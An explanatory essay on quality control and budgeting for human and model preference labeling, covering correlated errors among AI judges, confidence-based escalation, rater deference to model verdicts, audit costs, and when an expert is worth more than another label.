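In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers who viewed AI more favorably deferred to it more, leaving more of the planted errors uncorrected. However, over half the workers did not answer the questions about their attitudes.

For preferences, it is safer to have the rater record her choice first and then show her only comments she can verify, such as "The prompt says Monday and the firm email says Sunday." A comment like "The firm email is better" is a verdict she may adopt.

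### Casting an extra vote

Extra votes help only if the voters make different mistakes, and language models often make the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about how two sentences relate, each of which 100 people had already answered. A standard formula converts the votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

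effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is about 2.2. On the main dataset, the panel's majority matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the panel. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9% of questions.

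The same pattern holds for preference pairs. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that ten judges built from five small open models were worth about 3.5 independent votes. They also tested three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each chose the better response in 91–93% of RewardBench pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were worth about 1.4 independent ones. Their majority was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than the best model alone.

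Using models from different companies may not make their errors independent. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models were about as correlated across companies as within one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found more correlation within a company, and also more between accurate models. Mixing strong and weak models made errors more independent, but the mixed panel's majority was right only 91.5% of the time. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected human preferences about advertising in chatbot responses and found that a majority vote of eight untrained judges did worse than one judge trained on human preferences.

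A team can instead use disagreement between models to decide when to ask a person. In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) had two models judge 800 claims from reviews of scientific papers, choosing among four labels such as "supported" and "partially supported". The models disagreed on 40% of the claims when judging from the authors' replies and 43% when judging from the papers. A human annotator then saw both labels in random order, without the models' names. Neither label was right in 8.1% of the disputes based on the replies and 10.3% of those based on the papers.

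Those shares may be too low, because a person who sees two candidate answers may settle for one of them. The arbitration also left out claims on which the models agreed. When two people labeled 300 claims independently, their consensus matched the automated labels 90.3% of the time. A preference form that offers only A and B would hide cases where neither model's answer is adequate. This is another reason to let the arbiter leave a comparison undecided.

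### Deciding alone unless it is unsure

JEV is a commercial service that returns a probability for each possible label and no explanation. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) showed JEV each pair of responses in both orders and averaged the results. If JEV gave one response a probability of at least 90%, they accepted that verdict. Otherwise, GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive OpenAI model, judged the pair without seeing JEV's answer.

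On 1,610 pairs not used to set the threshold, this procedure escalated 31% and was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. The study's figures imply that about 2% of the verdicts accepted from JEV were wrong. On two harder sets in a live test, the procedure matched GPT-6's accuracy but escalated 74% of pairs. The escalated pairs went to another model, so the study doesn't show how well human reviewers would handle them. If people judged these pairs instead, they would have about 315 of every 1,000 comparisons to review in the first case and 742 in the second.

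The threshold has to suit the team's own material. Li and colleagues recommend testing both judges on about 100 labeled pairs from the team's work, then picking the lowest threshold at which the combination stays within two points of the stronger judge, even on a pessimistic estimate. An earlier threshold, which they chose for a different second model, did not suit the harder benchmark. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to choose it came from that benchmark, and the combination later lost 4.8 points there.

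Escalation also fails when the first model is confident and wrong. JEV was right on 85% of pairs in which both responses had the same style, but only 77% when the worse one was more elaborate. Its confidence also predicted its errors less well when the worse response was more elaborate. The firm email to the landlord, with its legal language and wrong day, is an example of such a response. When JEV had to spot made-up content in general responses with no source to check against, it matched human labels 53.5% of the time, close to chance, but its average confidence was 0.91.

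A second model can't correct errors that both models make. On one difficult benchmark, GPT-6 also got 15 of the 75 items that JEV got wrong. On tasks with written scoring criteria, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that other models repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors.

#### A reward model that checks its own training data

Skywork's team let models decide on a much larger scale. In the first stage, people labeled a relatively small set of pairs, and language models labeled others using similar human-labeled pairs as examples. This produced about a million pairs over eight rounds. The second stage filtered tens of millions of existing pairs with no human labeling. The team kept a pair as labeled if the current reward model agreed with its label, and otherwise let language models decide, again with human-labeled examples. The team also filtered pairs with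 a separate reward model trained only on human-verified labels.

Much of the improvement seems to have come from the human labels. In a test of one round, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar human-labeled examples added 0.9 points compared with plain model labeling. *Skywork-Reward-V2* suggests that the 0.1-point gain may be small partly because its model judges were weak, so stronger models might do better.

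Keeping old labels that the reward model already agrees with can strengthen mistakes they share, such as favoring long answers, because those pairs go back into the training data. The second reward model, trained on human labels, can catch some of these mistakes, but only if the people who supplied those labels did not make the same ones.

A team faces a similar problem if it reviews labels with a model closely related to the one it is training. Hossain and colleagues found error correlations of 0.36–0.39 between two judges trained from the same model with different random seeds, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Replacing one version of a model with another therefore adds little independent checking.

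### When people disagree about the pair

Agreement with human labels is a misleading target when people have different tastes. Suppose two thirds of raters prefer the firm email. Two raters chosen at random agree 56% of the time, but a model that always picks the firm email agrees with a random rater 67% of the time. The model looks more reliable than a person because it always gives the majority's answer. If the team adds the model's vote to those of two raters, the labels exaggerate the majority's preference, as they would if the third vote came from a human reviewer who likes firm emails.

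Which people the model agrees with matters too. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) ran three open models on comparisons from MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two experts had judged each pair of responses. When the two groups' labels differed, the models matched the crowd in 40–46% of cases, the experts in 33–34%, and neither in 20–27%. With only two people in each group, many of those labels depended on how Jha broke ties. The models also reversed their preference in 24–45% of comparisons when the order of the responses changed.

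Models' uncertainty may help a team find items that people would disagree about. On questions about court opinions, *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found models were less certain where three human annotators agreed less. But disagreement between models doesn't always mean people would disagree. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people judged 23 pairs, 21 of which the researchers chose because models disagreed. Agreement between people ranged from 40% to 100%.

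Low confidence can also mean either that the model can't identify the better email or that it correctly predicts people will disagree, and the confidence score alone doesn't show which. A reviewer may be able to settle the first case, but the team would learn more about the second from several raters.

### When everyone starts to agree

Showing the model's verdict to raters can improve audit results without improving the labels. Suppose a rater and a model each pick the right answer in 80% of comparisons that have one, and their errors are independent. They agree 68% of the time. If the rater sees the model's verdict and adopts it in half of their disagreements, regardless of who is right, agreement rises to 84%. Her accuracy stays at 80%, because she loses as many right answers as she gains.

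The model will also appear to improve if the team evaluates it against labels from people who saw its suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found that using such labels significantly raised the models' measured performance.

A drop in objections from human reviewers can be just as hard to interpret. After Scale AI put its debate system before the final human check, the share of items that reviewers flagged fell from 9% to 1%. A system that catches 82% of errors would cut a 9% error rate to roughly 2%, so most of the drop could come from fewer errors. But reviewers may look less carefully at items they know have passed an automated check. The company could measure this by planting known errors among those items.

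### Which checks should stay blind and human

People should do the following checks without seeing the model's verdict:

- **The reference labels.** A team needs these to set thresholds and find errors that its models share. If a model matches 90 of 100 blind human labels, its true rate could be anywhere from 82% to 95%, so a few hundred would be better. The team should repeat the test whenever the model changes. Even a hosted model can shift, as JEV did when it changed 7 of 350 verdicts between two rounds of data collection.
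- **A random sample of labels that nobody disputed.** This should include labels that the model accepted alone and those on which it agreed with the rater. Shared errors are in these groups, and no flag will bring them to a reviewer.
- **The first choice in any matter of taste.** A model can predict which email people would prefer, but the team is paying to find out which one this rater prefers.
- **The fixed comparisons for detecting drift.** If raters see a model's comments on these, an update to the model can look like a change in the raters' standards.
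- **Appeals against a model's flag.** A second model may repeat the first one's mistake, so a person should judge the comparison before reading the flag.

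## What does each layer cost, and when is an expert a better buy than another label?

Published budgets for preference labeling are hard to find, so any estimate has to start from wages and a few assumptions about time. Even a rough estimate shows which checks are expensive and what else the same money could buy.

### What reviewers earn

*Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an essay by circe, gives a rare figure for what reviewers are paid. It describes a friend who wrote math problems for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI. Outlier advertised $50 an hour, but half the tasks it assigned were reviews of other people's prompts, which paid $25. Someone who split their hours evenly between the two would average $37.50, and less after counting questions that the model solved too quickly, for which Outlier paid nothing. This is a second-hand account of one worker, who wrote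 problems with right answers rather than labeling preferences, but it suggests that reviewers don't always earn more per hour than the people they check.

The Nation (2025) reports that generalist raters at GlobalLogic, a contractor whose US workers help train Google's AI, started at $16 an hour, while "super raters", who usually had a master's degree or doctorate, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work. According to HR Grapevine (2025), super raters reportedly earned $28–32 an hour if GlobalLogic hired them directly and $18–22 if they came through subcontractors. The extra pay seems to reward qualifications rather than authority over other raters. At the top of the range, circe mentions an advertised rate of $80 an hour for people with PhDs.

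All of these are wages. A client also pays the vendor's fee, which could be large.

### The cost of one finished comparison

The cost has five parts:

cost per comparison = L + s × L + a × R + e × D + M / n

L is the cost of one label, and s is the share of comparisons that get a second one. Reviewers audit a share a of the comparisons, and each check costs R, the review time multiplied by the reviewer's wage. A share e of the comparisons goes to an adjudicator, who costs D per dispute. M is the cost of a calibration meeting, and n is the number of comparisons the team finishes between meetings.

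This example applies the formula to ten raters who together finish 2,000 comparisons a week. The raters earn $16, GlobalLogic's starting wage, and the reviewers earn $30, the middle of the range for super raters hired directly. The times and shares are assumptions.

| Layer | Assumption | Cost per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| First label | 6 minutes at $16 an hour | $1.60 |
| Second label | 10% of comparisons | $0.16 |
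| Audit | 175 of every 1,000, 6 minutes each at $30 an hour | $0.53 |
| Adjudication | 2.8% of comparisons, 10 minutes each at $30 an hour | $0.14 |
| Weekly meeting | $330 for every 2,000 comparisons | $0.17 |
| Total | | about $2.60 |

The adjudication rate is based on the assumption that two raters disagree on 28% of the comparisons they both label, as OpenAI's raters did. The meeting costs $240 for 90 minutes of ten raters' time and $90 for three hours of the leader's time.

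Checking adds about $1.00 to a label that costs $1.60, and the audit accounts for more than half of the added cost. The audit's cost per comparison depends heavily on batch size. A batch of 10,000 needs only a little over 200 checks to keep the same risks, which brings the audit down to 6 or 7 cents per comparison. But if that batch fails, the team has to deal with 10,000 labels instead of 1,000. Reviewing every comparison would cost $3.00 apiece, nearly twice as much as the original label.

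Meetings cost little per label. Holding them monthly instead of weekly would save about 12 cents per comparison, so whether they improve the labels matters more than their cost. On some projects the client pays nothing for meetings because the raters bear the cost. Entering zero for meetings in the formula then leaves out the raters' expense. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, Outlier workers from five countries said their training and meeting hours were mostly unpaid. One in the United States estimated earning less than $5 an hour once all the unpaid work was included.

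### What the same money buys in accuracy

If one rater's label costs 1 unit, a label from an expert who takes just as long but earns $80 an hour instead of $16 costs 5. Assume for now that every comparison has a right answer, which raters find 80% of the time and the expert finds 90% of the time.

Raters may make errors independently or share some of them. In the table, "30% shared" means that all the raters give the same answer, right or wrong, on 30% of comparisons and make errors independently on the rest. The costs are for independent errors.

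| Design | Cost | Independent errors | 30% shared | 50% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Majority of three | 3 | 89.6% | 86.7% | 84.8% |
| Majority of five | 5 | 94.2% | 89.9% | 87.1% |
| Two raters, expert settles disputes | 3.6 | 92.8% | 89.0% | 86.4% |
| Two raters, up to three more on disputes | 2.7 | 92.7% | 88.9% | 86.3% |
| Expert alone | 5 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

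If errors are independent, five ordinary raters do better than one expert for the same money. Voting can be made cheaper still by stopping as soon as one answer has a majority that the remaining votes can't overturn, as Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) do in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*. With this rule, a majority of three takes 2.3 votes on average and a majority of five takes 3.6. The team could therefore have a majority of five for the price of sending disputes to the expert, and gain more than a percentage point of accuracy.

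Shared errors change the ranking. When raters share half their answers, the expert working alone is the most accurate option, and even an unlimited number of raters would only match her 90% accuracy. This assumes she doesn't share their mistakes. If she also prefers long answers, for example, she can't correct the raters' bias towards them.

A more accurate expert also changes the comparison. If she is right 95% of the time and the raters' errors are independent, she alone is more accurate than a majority vote of five raters. Using her only to settle disputes gives 94.4% accuracy and costs 3.6 units instead of 5.

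### What an expert is worth on a dispute

When two equally good raters disagree, their votes cancel out, and the team can pay for either an expert or more raters. If raters are right 80% of the time on such comparisons, the majority of three further votes is right 89.6% of the time. This takes 2.3 labels on average, because the third vote is needed only when the first two differ. An expert who is right 90% of the time is therefore worth about the price of 2.3 labels, and is too expensive at the price of five.

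But disputed comparisons tend to be harder than the rest, and raters who are right 80% of the time overall may do much worse on them. The number of labels it takes to match an expert then rises quickly:

| Raters right on disputes | Expert right on disputes | Votes needed to match her | Average labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | Best of 3 | 2.3 |
| 70% | 90% | Best of 9 | 6.9 |
| 65% | 82% | Best of 9 | 7.1 |
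| 50% | Anything higher | No number is enough | – |

An expert who costs 5 is a good buy in every row except the first. A super rater on $30 an hour costs only 1.9 times as much as a $16 rater, so she would be worth hiring in every row, but only if she is that much more accurate, which her degree doesn't establish. The team can test this by planting difficult comparisons with known answers and recording how often the raters and the expert get them right.

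None of this applies to disputes about taste. An expert who prefers firm emails adds only one more vote for them, but costs five times as much as another label.

### OpenAI's majority of three

On comparisons that several people labeled for OpenAI's summarization team, a single rater agreed with the team's researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time. The majority would have agreed 81% of the time if the researchers had always been right and the raters had made independent errors.

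The researchers' own inconsistency explains the shortfall about as well as shared errors among the raters would. The researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons, which is what we would expect if each was right about 84% of the time. A rater who agrees with such a researcher 72% of the time would be right about 82% of the time. If three such raters made independent errors, their majority vote would be right 92% of the time but would agree with a researcher only 78% of the time, close to the observed 77%. So voting may have raised the labels' accuracy by about 9 points, although measured agreement rose by only 5.

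The same calculation works if "right" means only "the more popular choice", and in that case the majority vote made the labels more typical but no more correct. The figures can't show which meaning applies. The 72% and 77% come without margins of error, while the 73% has a margin of 4 points and comes from a different set of comparisons, so a gap of a point or two means little.

With 3,000 labels, the team could have 3,000 comparisons at 72% agreement or 1,000 at 77%, and it usually chose the larger number.

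### Another label or a new comparison?

At $1.60 per label, taking the majority of three labels, but skipping the third when the first two agree, costs an extra $2.11 per comparison and corrects about 96 labels in every 1,000. Each corrected label therefore costs $22, which would buy almost 14 new comparisons.

By a rough estimate, labeling new comparisons helps a model much more than adding labels to the same ones. In a formula that Lin and colleagues take from learning theory, the number of examples a model needs grows with 1/(1 − 2 × error rate)², if we ignore smaller terms. By this measure, 3,000 comparisons labeled once each with a 20% error rate are equivalent to 3,000 × 0.6² = 1,080 perfectly labeled ones. Using the same 3,000 labels to label 1,000 comparisons three times each reduces the error rate to 10.4%, but those comparisons are equivalent to only about 627 perfectly labeled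 ones.

They are also a better buy than the expert's labels. Her label has a 10% error rate and is worth 0.64 of a perfect one, compared with 0.36 for a rater's, so for training data it is worth at most 1.8 times the price of a rater's label. But the formula treats errors as random noise that averages out. If raters consistently favor long answers, the model will learn to do so from 3,000 labels just as surely as from 1,000, and fewer labels from an expert without that bias may be the better buy.

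New comparisons also have to cost very little to prepare. With early stopping, taking the majority of three labels becomes the better buy once preparing a comparison costs more than about 0.8 of a label, or $1.25 in this example. Taking prompts from a chat log and having a model write two responses probably costs far less than that. A math problem that takes a specialist an hour to write costs $50, so a second or third label adds little to the total and is worth buying.

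In *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (2010), which extends a 2008 conference paper by Sheng and colleagues, Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues compared relabeling examples with labeling new ones on eight ordinary classification datasets. They simulated labelers by flipping correct labels at random, then trained decision trees on the results. On one dataset, with labelers who were right 60% of the time, relabeling the same 100 examples beat labeling new ones. With labelers who were right 80% of the time and only 50 examples, labeling new examples worked better, because relabeling soon made the 50 labels almost perfect but 50 examples were too few to learn from.

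They then assumed that a new example cost three times as much as a label. When labelers were right 60% of the time, taking the majority vote of five labels beat using single labels on seven of the eight datasets and tied on the other. Keeping the spread of votes as a soft label worked better still, but this advantage disappeared when labelers were more accurate.

Lin and colleagues asked why the answer varied so much. In their simulations, relabeling helped most under three conditions:

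- The model was flexible enough to memorize mistakes. Decision trees benefited from relabeling, while logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, usually did better with single labels unless the data had many features.
- The labelers were moderately accurate. Very good labelers don't need correcting, and a vote among very poor ones improves little.
- The budget was small. With labelers who were right 75% of the time, single labels overtook relabeling at a budget of about 60,000 labels. With labelers who were right 55% of the time, they did so at about 4,000.

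The second result is surprising, but a majority vote adds little accuracy when labelers are barely better than chance. If three people are each right 55% of the time, their majority is right only 57% of the time.

For a reward model, these conditions conflict. The model is extremely flexible and its raters are often moderately accurate, which both favor relabeling, but the large budgets of commercial projects favor single labels. The 60,000 figure comes from small decision trees that learned to separate two artificial clusters of points, so it isn't a reliable guide to where the crossover lies for a language model. OpenAI found that filtering out doubtful labels generally made the reward model worse, which suggests that quantity matters a great deal, at least for summaries.

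### Weighting raters instead of buying more labels

A team can also get more from the labels it already has by trusting some raters more than others. The Dawid-Skene model (1979) starts from the majority votes, then alternates between estimating each rater's reliability and estimating the right answers. It represents each rater with a confusion matrix, which records how often the rater gives each possible answer for each right answer.

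In the simplest case, where each rater is equally accurate on both answers, a vote from someone who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)):

| Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.62 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 95% | 2.94 |

If two raters who are each right 80% of the time agree on a label, and an expert who is right 90% of the time disagrees with them, the chance that she is right is only 36%, assuming everyone's errors are independent. The team should let her overrule them only if she is right more than 94% of the time. Sending her only the items on which the two raters disagree avoids this problem, because their votes cancel out.

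When responses appear in random order, a confusion matrix that labels preferences "left" and "right" can show little except that a rater favors one side of the screen. The labels "longer" and "shorter" can reveal a bias toward longer or shorter responses. Suppose a rater is right 95% of the time when the longer response is better and 65% of the time when the shorter one is. When she chooses the longer response, the odds that it is better rise by a factor of only 2.7 (0.95/0.35), compared with 13 (0.65/0.05) when she chooses the shorter one, because she rarely chooses the shorter one by mistake.

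Knowing which labelers are accurate can be worth more than adding votes. Ipeirotis and colleagues give a formula for the accuracy of a majority vote among three labelers with different abilities. If they are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, the majority is right 90.2% of the time, so paying all three improves accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points over the best one alone.

The weights are hard to estimate. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) point out in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* that teams rarely collect more than three to five labels per item, and that with so few the method improves only slightly on a majority vote. With one label per item it fails completely, because each label is its own majority and every rater therefore appears to be perfect.

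Their solution is to train a model on the single labels and see how often each rater agrees with its predictions. Someone who clicks at random will agree less often than a careful rater. The method then gives unreliable raters' labels less weight and retrains the model. Under the guarantee they proved, labeling each item once is the best use of a fixed budget if workers are at least 82.5% accurate. In image experiments, single labels worked best even when workers were much less accurate than that.

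The result depends on the method. In one simulation where only a fifth of the workers were reliable and the rest guessed, single labels were best with the new method, but with standard Dawid-Skene weights the model improved as labels per image rose from one to five. A team that can't identify its guessers may therefore still need some repeated labels.

The gains on real data were also modest. Khetan and colleagues trained models to recognize objects in photographs, using all nine workers' labels for each photograph. On a score where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.433 with a majority vote, 0.447 with Dawid-Skene weights and 0.451 with the new method. Training on the correct labels gave 0.512, so the new method closed less than a quarter of the gap between a majority vote and correct labels.

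The proof also assumes that every item has a correct answer. With preferences, the model learns the majority's taste, so the new method can penalize careful raters with unusual taste, as Dawid-Skene weights can. It is safer to identify guessers with planted comparisons that have a clear factual answer and count everyone else's votes equally.

### Which comparisons deserve the extra money

Reviewing every comparison in the same way wastes money on easy cases. A team could instead label everything once, train a reward model, and relabel only the comparisons where the model strongly disagrees with the rater. If half of those labels are wrong, getting a second vote on each, and a third where the first two differ, would take about five labels for each net correction, compared with almost 14 if the team did the same for every comparison. The saving depends on how well the model's disagreements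 identify wrong labels. If they mostly identify raters with unusual tastes, the team would be paying to remove those tastes from the data.

Ipeirotis and colleagues found that repeatedly relabeling the items with the most divided votes works badly. The extra labels keep going to a few items and never reach those where the first votes were unanimous and wrong. They got better results by choosing items based on the estimated chance that the current majority would change. On their measure, that chance is 31% after a vote of two to one but only about 2% after 60 to 40, although the second vote is more evenly divided. The problem is probably worse with preferences, because extra votes won't resolve a split when people's tastes are almost equally divided.

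Lin, Mausam and Weld (2016) report in *Re-Active Learning* that standard methods for choosing the next item to label perform poorly when relabeling is also an option. They propose new methods that weigh relabeling an old item against labeling a new one.

Nguyen, Wallace and Lease (2015), in *Combining Crowd and Expert Labels using Decision Theoretic Active Learning*, added experts as an option. The task was to decide which medical abstracts belonged in a review of the evidence on a clinical question. They had expert decisions and five crowd labels for every abstract in four such reviews, each with 1,664 to 8,071 abstracts. They priced an expert label at 100 crowd labels, assuming a crowdworker might earn $1.50 an hour and a physician $150. They counted missing a relevant abstract as ten times worse than including an irrelevant one.

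They simulated four strategies. Buying only crowd labels reduced errors quickly at first, but then the improvement stalled. Buying only expert labels reduced errors slowly at first but did well with a large budget. A third strategy, which called in the expert whenever the crowdworkers disagreed, spent too much on experts early on and never corrected the abstracts that all five crowdworkers got wrong.

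Before each purchase, the fourth strategy estimated how much a crowd or expert label on a given abstract would reduce the expected loss, and divided that by the label's price. It bought mostly crowd labels at first and shifted towards expert labels later. It was clearly the best strategy on a small budget. On larger budgets, simpler strategies sometimes matched or beat it on the two reviews held out for the final test.

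The principle applies to preferences better than the algorithm does. Nguyen and colleagues treated the expert as infallible, which is reasonable when people who screen abstracts agree 96–97% of the time. If experts agree on only 73% of comparisons, the algorithm would overestimate the value of their labels, and a team using it would pay for experts' taste as if it were a correction. A preference team could use the same calculation for comparisons that depend on facts, such as emails with legal claims, where an expert can correct errors.

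Newer systems can also assign items to language models. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes one such system for labeling at an e-commerce company. It estimates whether a model can answer an item directly, needs slower and more expensive reasoning, or is unreliable either way, in which case a person should decide. The team then uses people's answers to improve the system. The evaluation covers one workflow with written rules and treats human review as correct, although the paper notes that people can be inconsistent on subjective rules. In preference labeling, a router may send an item to a person simply because people disagree about it, and then three ordinary raters would tell the team more than one expert.

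Experts are easiest to justify where the team will use each label many times. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gave its labeling models up to eight human-labeled pairs as examples. At $80 an hour, a six-minute expert label costs $8. If the team used each expert label as an example 1,000 times, eight of them would add about 6 cents to the cost of a model's label. A mistake in one of those examples could also mislead the model up to 1,000 times, so it makes sense to pay for a second expert's opinion on each.
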